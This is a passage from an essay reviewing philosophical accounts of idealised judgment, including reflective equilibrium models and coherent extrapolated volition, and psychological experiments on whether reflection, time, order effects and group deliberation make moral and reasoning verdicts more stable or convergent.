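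Sobel objects more generally that human limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, people may treasure a friendship partly because they have time for only a few. An adviser without that limit might care about friendship less, or in a way that the person she advises would not recognise. The more the theorist improves the adviser, the weaker the link that Loeb found attractive becomes.

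How much this matters depends on the question. An evaluator can learn everything relevant to the boiler answer in an afternoon without becoming a different person. The kidney cases are harder because a judge may need to know what it is like to live each patient's life before they can know how much five more years would mean to that patient.

### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our responses settle what is valuable should care about improved responses. He compares this with checking that a watch has a good battery, which we do because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, whatever it read would be correct, and there would be no such reason to check the battery. Improving the conditions of judgment likewise has an obvious point if judgments track an independent truth, but on Railton's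 and Firth's theories they do not.

Sobel (2009) replies that subjectivists, who ground a person's good in her own attitudes, have their own reason to look to informed desires. His example of someone who would love pineapple if she tried it suggests a possible reason. Before she tastes it, her indifference is not really an attitude to the taste of pineapple, so information gives her a desire about the right thing. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Normative Reasons* answers Enoch with an analogy to colour. Even if being red is a matter of how things look to people, we can still specify which viewing conditions count. We do need to be able to get a colour wrong, but on this view that doesn't commit us to colours that exist independently of viewers.

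The pineapple reply works well when a person is simply unfamiliar with the thing she is judging. It gives less support to stronger improvements, such as unlimited intelligence or perfect consistency, because they do more than acquaint her with it.

The dispute also affects what a failure to converge would mean. If careful judgments track an independent truth, two careful people who reach conflicting judgments cannot both be right, so there is reason to look for a mistake. But it is possible that neither person is mistaken if careful judgments constitute the truth.

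### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have no ideal observers to consult, and in practice most moral and political philosophers use a method closer to reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, a person begins with considered judgments, which she makes when she is reasonably well informed, not upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that fit these judgments and explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree.

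In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only tidies up her initial views. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and the sciences, and she may end up with very different views. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the possibilities, so wide equilibrium is an ideal.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the clash between principles and judgments with three familiar cases. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and third judgments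 but contradicts the second. A person could give up the second judgment or look for another principle, and the informal method of reflective equilibrium does not tell her which to do.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that does. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences, along with the arguments that connect them. A person accepts some of the sentences, which are her commitments, and adopts a few as her theory. Her position gets a score made up of three parts:

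- **Account** is higher the more closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- **Systematicity** is higher when a few principles imply many sentences.
- **Faithfulness** is higher when she has kept more of her initial commitments.

In the main examples, the total score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

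Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, because there are finitely many positions and the score never falls. It does not always stop at the best position, because each step improves one half of the position while holding the other half fixed. From 500 random starting points on one topic, 95% of the runs reached a position that no other position outscored. When they instead used four fixed starting points and varied the weights at random, 88% did.

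One person can also have two positions tied for best. Suppose two principles, P and Q, bear on five particular judgments. P implies judgments 1, 2 and 3 and the denial of 4. Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 2. Someone who starts by accepting all five judgments has exactly as much reason to adopt P as Q.

| Judgment | Start | If she settles on P | If she settles on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | accepts | no view |
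| 2 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 5 | accepts | no view | accepts |

In the run that ended with Q, she first adopted two principles, Q and judgment 1. She gave up judgment 2 because Q contradicts it. She then dropped judgment 1 from her theory, since a theory with one principle is more systematic, and finally from her commitments, because nothing supported it any more. A random choice between equally good first steps sent her towards Q. In a real person, whichever case came to mind that morning might break the tie. If she had begun by rejecting judgment 4, there would have been no tie and she would have settled on P.

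How common such ties are depends on the topic. Freivogel generated 13,000 artificial topics of seven sentences each, with random arguments, and gave each topic two random starting points. He looked only at runs that ended in a full equilibrium, meaning a best-scoring position in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 77% led to exactly one, so a person reflecting from one of these starting points usually had only one such endpoint.

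Two people usually reached different equilibria. When their starting points on a topic each led to exactly one equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of cases. Reflection did bring people closer together. Only 7% of pairs had initial commitments that were compatible, meaning one person could hold both sets without contradiction, but 31% of the pairs of equilibria were compatible. Sentence-by-sentence agreement also rose slightly. Freivogel attributes this convergence to systematicity, since few theories imply a great deal from a small number of principles. However, 17% of the pairs that began with compatible views ended with incompatible ones.

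He also tried every possible starting point on 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 of the 2,186 possible starting points for seven sentences led to a full equilibrium, and those 870 reached only 22 different endpoints. The method therefore rules out many combinations of views. It does much less to narrow the verdicts on individual sentences, since on every topic each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and denied in another. Someone who wants to know whether a particular act is right could therefore get either answer, depending on where they started.

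These figures describe random logical puzzles and are not direct evidence about people. Colleagues who share an upbringing and a profession would start closer together than Freivogel's random pairs. But a realistic topic has many more than seven sentences, which he expects would produce more ties. The results also depend on the weights, and nobody knows what weights a person ought to use. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later and wider test of the model and three variants, could not determine which performs best in general.

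In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person can see every relevant sentence from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) considers people who meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when somebody invents a new thought experiment. One example is someone who believes in maximising average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. She could ignore her intuition that eugenics is wrong, set the case aside for now, change the principle, or allow more exceptions to it. All four are legitimate, and two people who start out identical may choose differently.

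In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, every person reached an equilibrium, but the members of a group rarely converged on just a few equilibria. They could fail to do so even when they shared their intuitions, their starting principles and their way of revising them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built the model to favour convergence, and they infer that real people reflecting alone would do no better. They suspect that communities which do reach a shared equilibrium get there because their members talk to one another, which the simulated people could not do.

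### Extrapolated judgment

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI system. It applies the idea of the informed adviser to all of humanity. The system would act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, wherever those improved selves agreed. The proposal does not assume that they would agree about everything, but the system would have very little to act on if they agreed about very little.

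In "On the limits of idealized values", Joe Carlsmith asks which extrapolation of a person's values should have authority. A person could become better informed, more intelligent or more experienced in many orders and to many degrees, and the resulting selves might want different things. Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which of them has authority. Someone who consults her ideal self must first decide what sort of self to consult, and he thinks this decision is partly up to her.

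Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power in a society would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They think this is unlikely. People agree as much as they do now, they argue, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate values can all support them. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences will both want to cure malaria. But if technology let each of them fully pursue their own ideal, the person who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

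They also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

The analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together, which is the point in dispute. Walkers who start in different directions can still meet if they are all heading down into the same valley. In Freivogel's simulations, reflection left people slightly more alike on average. But his simulated people worked with a fixed list of sentences, while real reflection keeps raising new questions, each a new chance to diverge.

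Better information should bring people into agreement in some cases. If two people disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, they will agree once they know the consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual disputes and point out errors of reasoning that people would accept as errors. Forethought's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who speculates that progress on philosophical problems has been slow because human brains are badly suited to them. If so, surveys that find professional philosophers divided are weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people who made no errors could still differ in their starting points and in how they think one ought to reflect. Many people would also ignore the conclusions they would reach by reflecting. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect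 that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

In their main argument, they consider moral realism and anti-realism in turn. They accept that people would be more likely to reach the same beliefs if realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. But the true morality might be very strange to us, and people might not want to follow it. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people to act, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may learn it and carry on as before.

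If there are no such facts, and the right view for each person is the one they would reach by reflecting in the way they endorse, motivation is less of a problem but agreement is harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ethics as having many "free parameters". Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no one has yet had. The process of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, and how far one is willing to move from one's present views. These resemble the weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness that Beisbart and colleagues had to choose before running their model.

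In the realist half of their argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly discuss whether people would act on their verdicts, and they are fairly optimistic that the verdicts themselves would converge. In the anti-realist half, they argue directly against convergence, but they set a very high standard for agreement. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so small differences in values matter enormously. Raters can agree on whether a chatbot gave a tenant good advice while leaving most of the free parameters in their moral views open.

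People whose views never converge might also strike a bargain. In one of the essay's examples, a group that wants an ordinary human utopia takes the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies that humanity can reach, so each side gets nearly everything it wants.

### Whether reflection can check itself

All these proposals assume that reflection improves judgment. Hilary Kornblith challenged this assumption in *On Reflection* (2012), and *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection* (Stephens and Tjøstheim 2020) sets out his two objections. The first is to the view, held by some philosophers, that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person has reflected on it and found it justified. Reflecting produces another belief, that the first one is justified. By the same standard this belief needs checking too, and so on without end. The second objection is that psychological evidence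 shows that reflection is often unreliable and tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

In repeated evaluation, the regress means that no review is enough to justify its own verdict. If the quick rating of the boiler answer counts only once a careful review has endorsed it, the careful review needs its own endorsement. This problem differs from oscillation because it would remain even if every review reached the same verdict as the one before it.

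The regress is a strong objection for anyone who wants a guarantee, but a much weaker one for someone who only wants to be right more often. Suppose first verdicts on yes-or-no questions are right 70% of the time. A review corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones, so 78% are right afterwards. Further reviews of the same quality raise this to 81% and then towards 83%, where it levels off. This improvement doesn't require anyone to certify the reviewers. At that point, though, each review still reverses about one verdict in six, half of them from right to wrong. If the first verdicts had been right 90% of the time, one such review would have lowered the figure to 86%. Whether reflection helps depends on how its error rates compare with those of the judgment it is checking, which is an empirical question.

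Stephens and Tjøstheim argue that reflection does add reliability. It lets a person recall past experiences, find patterns in them and adjust what she does, which is most useful in unfamiliar situations. They say that if this is right, it answers the regress on Kornblith's own terms, because he thinks only reliability matters.

In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) accepts Kornblith's reading of the psychological evidence but rejects his conclusion. Some of that evidence shows that people often don't know why they hold their beliefs. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left-hand end, then said they chose them for the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar replies that reflection does not need this kind of self-knowledge. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a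 guilty verdict without knowing what made her lean towards one.

Ambardekar accepts another of Kornblith's demands, that reflection should actually lead people to change their minds for the better. Reflecting alone may not do this. But people also reflect together, when someone disagrees with them and they have to give reasons. Ambardekar argues that Kornblith has not shown that this kind of reflection fails, but does not claim to have shown that it succeeds.

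Deliberating with others does not end the regress, since one can ask for a check on a panel's conclusion as easily as on one person's. But it can lower the error rate, because a colleague may raise an objection that the first evaluator did not want to look for. It could also have helped Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people, who reflected alone and drifted apart, to converge. However, a group can also converge on something false, as Sherif's participants did when they came to agree on how far a stationary spot of light had moved.

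## Experiments that give one person more time or a second look

Experiments can test part of what Kornblith and his critics dispute by giving one person a second look at a question and counting how often the verdict changes. The weakest kind of second look only repeats the question after a delay, and it measures the retest rate.

### The same question on another day

In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, about one answer in eight on the contested pairs differed from the participant's usual choice. Some participants always gave the same answer to a contested pair and others split their answers evenly, but only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

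Wavering depended more on how close the choice was for the person making it than on how many features they had to compare. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five listed features, as they did in the contested pairs, yet answers to it were 99% stable. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that participant gave to each feature, then scored both patients by those weights. The closer the two scores, the less stable the answers. A pair that is easy for someone who cares only about years of life gained may be hard for someone who also cares about time on the waiting list.

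The study also gave participants a much quicker second look. After each choice, a window named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let the participant go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the contested pairs. They departed from their usual answer several times as often when the same pair appeared again with the patients and their features in a new order. A second look a few seconds later mostly catches accidental choices, because the person hasn't yet had to think about the case afresh.

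Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The gap is small partly because each model in the between-person comparison was fitted to all of one person's sessions and so contained less noise. A better benchmark for the 80% figure is the 89% agreement between session models of an imaginary participant who always follows one fixed rule.

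Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with a similar design, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair went against the person's usual choice. The retest rate is higher, for the reason given earlier. Answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly divided. As in the smaller study, participants who took longer over the repeated pairs were somewhat less stable. About 1,400 people had started, so the 404 were probably more diligent than most.

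Some of this wavering could come from evaluators like the one who says "good" with a fixed probability of 0.7. If that explained all of it, two sessions a week apart would disagree no more than two sessions a day apart. Keswani and colleagues found that the disagreement between a person's session models grew with the time between sessions. The correlation was weak (0.12), but it suggests that some people's leanings were changing. For the participants least consistent on both of the study's measures, a model trained on one session also became less accurate at predicting later answers as more questions went by, in three of the four comparisons.

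The participants whose repeated answers were most stable came to choose in a simpler way, relying more and more on the features they cared about most. This could be useful convergence, if making many choices taught them what they valued, or fatigue, if they stopped reading the other features. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish the two, and nobody asked the participants at the time why they had changed.

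### A fast answer and a considered one

Psychologists who study reasoning often use a more controlled method, the two-response design. A participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, then takes as long as they like and answers the same question again. Valerie Thompson and colleagues used this design in 2011 to study when people rethink an answer. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys later added a short deadline and a memory task to the first stage, so that participants had little chance to deliberate. Because each person answers twice, the experimenter can see which people changed their answers, not just a difference between two groups.

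The design became popular because of a dispute about how reasoning works. Bago and De Neys found that correct second answers mostly followed first answers that were already correct, and that in most trials people kept their first answer. This counts against a familiar account in which intuition gives a quick and often wrong answer, and slower thinking then detects and corrects the error. If that account were right, correct second answers should mostly follow wrong first ones.

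The bat-and-ball problem is a standard case where a second answer can help. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) reports a pilot in which 88 people answered the problem twice. Eight (9%) were right the first time and 28 (32%) the second, so at least 20 people changed a wrong answer to the right one.

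The pilot also shows a weakness of asking twice. Another group of 106 people answered only once, as fast as they could, and 22% were right. A third group of 83 answered only once, after reflecting, and 35% were right. Considered answers were about equally good whether or not a fast one came first. But people who knew they would get a second try did much worse on their first than people who gave only a fast answer. They may have treated the first answer as a throwaway, in which case the jump from 9% to 32% exaggerates what reflection added. The gap between the two groups that answered once is smaller, 13 points.

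In their main experiment, Lawson and colleagues gave 1,706 people twelve statistical problems that tempt people into error. Most participants answered each problem only once, under one of four sets of instructions. The fast group gave the first answer that came to mind, the slow group had to reflect deeply, the incentive group could earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, and the control group gave its best answer.

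| Instructions | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Incentive | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Slow | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

The slow group scored over nine points higher than the fast group, mostly because rushing did harm. An experiment with only those two groups would therefore have overstated the benefit of slow thinking. People told to reflect scored 2.7 points higher than people who worked at their own pace, and whether this difference is statistically significant depends on which other variables the analysis includes. Lawson and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared a slow group with an uninstructed one on such problems. In evaluation, a reviewer with a three-minute limit may be making errors that she would avoid at her own pace, but telling an unhurried reviewer to think harder does little.

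One reason is that thinking longer can't supply knowledge people lack. In the best-known of the problems, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned with social justice, and many then rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That is impossible, since every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. Lawson and colleagues had tested at least a day before whether participants could apply the same rule in a plain setting, with a question about whether Sally's car is green, has Bluetooth speakers, or both. Each plain question a person got right multiplied their odds of solving a problem that used the same rule by about 1.8, compared with 1.2 for a plain question about a different rule.

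Paying people more has the same limit. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi that offered the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. Participants took much longer, but their success rate barely changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a short test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, it rose from about 35% to 48%. That test needs only simple arithmetic, which most people can do.

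The answers to all of these questions can be checked, so a change of answer can count as an improvement. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but the two-response design can still test whether deliberation shifts answers in a predicted direction. Some psychologists have held that people intuitively reject sacrificing one person to save several, and that deliberation overrides this intuition. If so, second answers should move towards sacrifice. Bago and De Neys ran the design on such dilemmas in 2019 and found that most people who chose sacrifice on reflection had already chosen it under time pressure. As with the reasoning problems, people usually kept their first answers.

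People remember an answer they gave a minute ago, so repeating it doesn't show that their judgment is stable over weeks, which is what matters. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in which 8% to 20% of people switched sides when asked again on another occasion.

### Instructions to reflect

Philosophers often test a theory by asking what people would say about an invented case. Over the past two decades, experimenters have found that ordinary people's answers vary with culture, wording and the order of questions. Some philosophers reply that these are snap judgments and that only careful ones count. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, call this the reflection defence. It assumes that careful reflection would bring people's verdicts closer to those of philosophers.

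They tested the assumption in five studies with just over 1,800 people in total. The cases concern knowledge and language, not morals, and they chose ones on which philosophers largely agree and lay people do not:

- Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped days ago. Most philosophers say she does not know what time it is.
- Kate has learned when Queen Elizabeth died, goes blank in the exam, and writes the correct year without conviction. Most philosophers say that if she knows the date she must also believe it.
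- A film executive approves a policy for profit, having heard that it will also make the films better, or in another version worse. Philosophers would not expect the difference to affect whether he knew.
- John has learned that "Gödel" proved a famous theorem, but a friend of Gödel's really proved it. Most philosophers say that John's word "Gödel" still refers to Gödel.

Each participant judged one version of one case. Some answered normally, and the rest were prompted to reflect in one of four ways: a forced delay of 40 to 60 seconds, double pay for the "right" answer, a warning that they would have to explain their answer, or a mathematical puzzle beforehand to get them thinking analytically.

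The prompts made almost no difference. Without a prompt, for instance, more than 80% of people said that Kate knew the date, and only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it said that she did. None of the prompts reliably changed either figure. Participants who took longer of their own accord gave the same answers as quicker ones, and so did those who scored higher on a questionnaire about liking analytic thought.

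Kneer and colleagues count 2 of 18 comparisons in which a prompt changed the answers. Both were in a repeat of the clock study, and both moved answers away from the philosophers' view. That count may be too high, because their separate tests show a clear difference for double pay but not for the warning about reasons (p = 0.15). With 18 comparisons, about one would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

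Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that the studies had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but little chance of detecting a small one. They argue that a small effect wouldn't rescue the reflection defence, since lay people and philosophers disagree so much on these cases. That is fair for their purpose, but it leaves the question of convergence more open, because a small shift at each step could add up if people kept reflecting.

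Comparing separate groups also hides individual changes. Suppose 60% of an unprompted group and 60% of a prompted group say that Wanda knows the time. These figures would be the same whether reflection changed nobody's mind or moved a fifth of people from "knows" to "doesn't know" and another fifth the other way. So the studies support the claim that brief reflection doesn't consistently shift verdicts in one direction on these questions, but they provide little evidence about whether any one person's verdict is stable.

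Defenders of reflection can also object that a minute's delay for someone earning twenty to fifty cents isn't the reflection they had in mind. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen describes something closer to a Socratic dialogue, in which a partner varies the examples and draws out what the person's answers imply. Kneer and colleagues grant that they did not test this, but answer that few philosophers' judgments would meet such a demanding standard, and that anyone who proposes a richer kind of reflection should explain why it matters. A dialogue also adds a second person and new arguments, so it would test a different kind of care.

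### Order and framing

Brief reflection can change verdicts in other settings. The clearest example is an experiment on people who should be unusually good at reflecting. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions in two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One version was Switch, where someone diverts a runaway boxcar, and the other was either Push, where someone shoves a man into its path, or Drop, where a lever drops him there.

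Half of the participants saw Switch first and half saw it second. The order affected their judgments, although it should make no difference to how bad an action is.

| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Order changed the ratings of Switch by a full point, but those of Push by less than a third of a point. People who have just condemned pushing a man to his death seem to judge diverting the boxcar more harshly, but approving of the diversion first does little to change how they judge the push. As a result, 45% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first, and only 24% did when Switch came first.

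Half of each group was told to reflect. Before every question they had to wait at least fifteen seconds and consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The median time on the first trolley case doubled from 49 seconds to 98, but the order effect did not shrink, and philosophers were about as susceptible to it as everyone else.

Reflection also made no detectable difference to framing effects, where two descriptions of the same options produce different choices. Some participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, and some read about a nuclear accident with a similar choice. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options described people saved and 79% when they described people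 dying. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

Responding to wording isn't always a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the frame had a weaker effect when a scenario came second, even though the wording was the same, because people's second choices shifted towards their first. They also think experts would have known the numbers were meant exactly. They leave open whether some other reading would make the pattern rational.

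A similar defence applies to the trolley cases. A person who judges Push first and then rates Switch more harshly for consistency is doing roughly what reflective equilibrium recommends. But someone who sees the cases in the other order can just as reasonably adjust for consistency, and ends up with different judgments. Each participant may therefore have reasoned acceptably even though the group's verdicts depended on the order of the cases.

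### Stable on reflection, dependent on order

The two experiments don't conflict, because they varied different things. Reflection left verdicts unchanged in one, while the order of the cases easily swayed them in the other. Kneer and colleagues showed each person a single case and varied how hard they thought about it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied what came before the case. For example, a person who sees Switch second may rate it 4 and still rate it 4 after a minute's thought, while a person who sees it first may rate it 3 and stay at 3. Both verdicts are stable under reflection, and they differ because of the order.

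Reflection can change people's judgments without bringing them closer together. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people told to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly, and that fewer of them rated the two trolley cases as equivalent, 39% against 54%. But reflection shifted the verdicts by about as much in both orders of presentation, so the gap between the orders remained. Similarly, if one group went from 50 to 35 and the other from 70 to 55, both would have changed their judgments considerably but would still be 20 points apart.

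An evaluator can't correct an order effect she doesn't notice, and she is unlikely to notice it because she has seen the cases in only one order and doesn't know what she would have said in the other. The instruction to consider different versions of the case was meant to help, and philosophers who knew the trolley problem could easily guess what was coming. It didn't work, at least within a minute or two. Someone who collects verdicts in both orders can see the effect and average it out, so improving the procedure helps more here than judging more carefully.

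The cases people saw also influenced the principles they endorsed, though unevenly. After the cases, participants said whether it is better, worse or the same to harm one person face to face in order to help several. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said harming in person was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. But the order of the cases did not affect whether philosophers accepted a principle about harming someone as a means, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found such an effect in 2012. General principles may be somewhat more stable than judgments about cases, or the earlier result may have been a fluke.

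### Scrutiny that distorts

More attention can also bias a verdict. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. Wilson and Schooler argued that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit those reasons.

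The jam study uses experts' ratings as its standard, and a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't obviously wrong. The worry applies more easily to evaluators who must justify a score. If a spelling mistake is easier to explain than a weak argument, a marker who has to list reasons may give the spelling too much weight. But Kneer and colleagues cite research in which listing reasons for and against each possible answer made people less overconfident, and a review which found that having to justify oneself reduces some biases and aggravates others. Whether giving reasons improves or worsens judgment probably depends on whether people can put the considerations that matter into words.

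In 2016 the psychologist Eugene Caruso and colleagues showed people footage of a shooting during a robbery, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion were more inclined to think the gunman had meant to kill, because he seemed to have had more time to think. Telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The slow-motion viewers had more time with the evidence and could see more detail, so by most measures they were more careful, but the extra care biased them.

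This is the simplest form of process drift. Slow motion makes almost any act look more deliberate, whether it was an accident or a murder. If a court replayed the footage at half speed and then at quarter speed, the jury's verdict might settle firmly on intent, and a second jury shown the same replays might well agree. Neither the stability of the verdict nor the agreement between the juries would be evidence that the gunman meant to kill.

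Forced delay might have a smaller effect of the same kind. Lawson and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people who deliberated seemed to choose worse than people who were distracted. Later work traced this result to the experimenters making the deliberating group spend far longer on the choice than people normally would. When people chose at their own pace, they did as well as the distracted group. Making an evaluator take more time than she would choose to may therefore have side effects.

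### From minutes to weeks

In most of these experiments, taking more care means less than a minute of extra thought. The slow group in Lawson and colleagues' study spent about eight seconds more per problem than the control group and gained 2.7 points. Extra time can't keep adding points at that rate, because many people would still lack the rule they needed. If it did, everyone would get every problem right after about two more minutes. Nobody knows how accuracy changes as people get much more time, so we can't use a small gain over seconds to work out how large the gain over weeks would be.

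Given weeks rather than minutes, a person can also look up the statute, learn the statistical rule, ask someone who has had a kidney transplant what the waiting was like, or forget her first answer and approach the question afresh. Lawson and colleagues' finding about rules suggests that such opportunities may matter more than thinking time. A fifteen-second delay doesn't reproduce a month spent learning how to judge evidence, so laboratory failures to improve judgment don't show that an evaluator who spends that month will fail.

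People's judgments may also drift more when they have more time. Keswani and colleagues measured changes over days and expect larger ones over longer periods. Some of these changes would come from a real change of mind and others from mood, and counting reversals doesn't distinguish the two.

The closest thing to long study in these experiments is the philosophers' training. Of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the principle usually discussed with it, 40% said they had a stable opinion on them beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equivalent when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, which is if anything a larger gap than for other philosophers. There were only 99 specialists, so the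 comparison is rough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, but still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist such effects.

The philosophers had studied for years, so their results count against the idea that time and familiarity are enough. But they gave their ratings in a minute or two, on a seven-point scale, without consulting anything they had written. A philosopher preparing an article on the trolley problem would work through the cases in several orders and notice if her ratings conflicted. The experiment tested the effect of experience with a question, but not of sustained work on a particular verdict.

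To test the second kind, researchers could ask people for a verdict on a contested question, give half of them a month of reading on it and the other half nothing, then ask everyone again, and once more a month later. The group that read nothing would supply the retest rate. Within the reading group, half would get the material in one order and half in reverse. If the two halves ended further apart than chance would explain, reading order would still affect verdicts after a month of study, as order did after a minute of reflection. If the gap was smaller than the one between philosophers who saw the trolley cases in different orders, that would be the first good sign that longer study does something a short delay can't. Such a study would cost far more than twenty cents per participant, and many people would drop out, as roughly seven in ten did over two weeks in Keswani and colleagues' study.

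## Experiments on juries, panels and citizen groups

Someone who studies a question alone, even for a month, meets only the objections she thinks of or comes across. In a discussion, other people can raise objections she missed, but her verdict may also change for reasons unrelated to the question, such as their confidence, status or impatience to finish. Experimenters usually collect each person's private verdict, let the group talk, and then collect a group verdict or a second private one. If several groups judge the same item, the experimenters can also see whether discussion brings the groups' verdicts closer together.

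### Mock juries and punitive damages

In some US civil cases, a jury can order the defendant to pay punitive damages, a punishment on top of compensation. These awards vary a great deal. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether juries vary less than their individual members, using more than 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors judged a case privately and then deliberated. The researchers measured their judgments in dollars and on a scale of how severely the defendant deserved to be punished.

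Juries' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median of their members' private figures, an effect Sunstein and colleagues call the severity shift.

Suppose six jurors hear that a company sold a heater it knew to be faulty. Privately they would award $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $1 million, so the median is $150,000. After an hour together they agree on $500,000. That is more than three times the median and higher than five of the six private figures. It is also well above their average of about $292,000, so the jurors didn't just split the difference. Verdicts like this were common in the experiment. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, an earlier draft by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, reports that in more than a fifth of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest private figure among its members.

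Sunstein and colleagues attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for higher awards persuade better than arguments for lower ones. In the heater case, a juror who wants $1 million can say that the company would not notice a fine of $150,000, while a juror who wants $100,000 agrees that the company behaved badly and has no equally ready reason why $300,000 is too much.

The rise in awards after discussion looks like process drift, because it happens whatever the heater company did. But Schkade and colleagues concede that nobody has an independent theory of what the awards should be, so the higher figure could be the better one. Perhaps jurors set their private figures too low because they had not yet thought about the company's profits. The experiment shows that discussion predictably raises awards, but it can't show whether the increase is a mistake.

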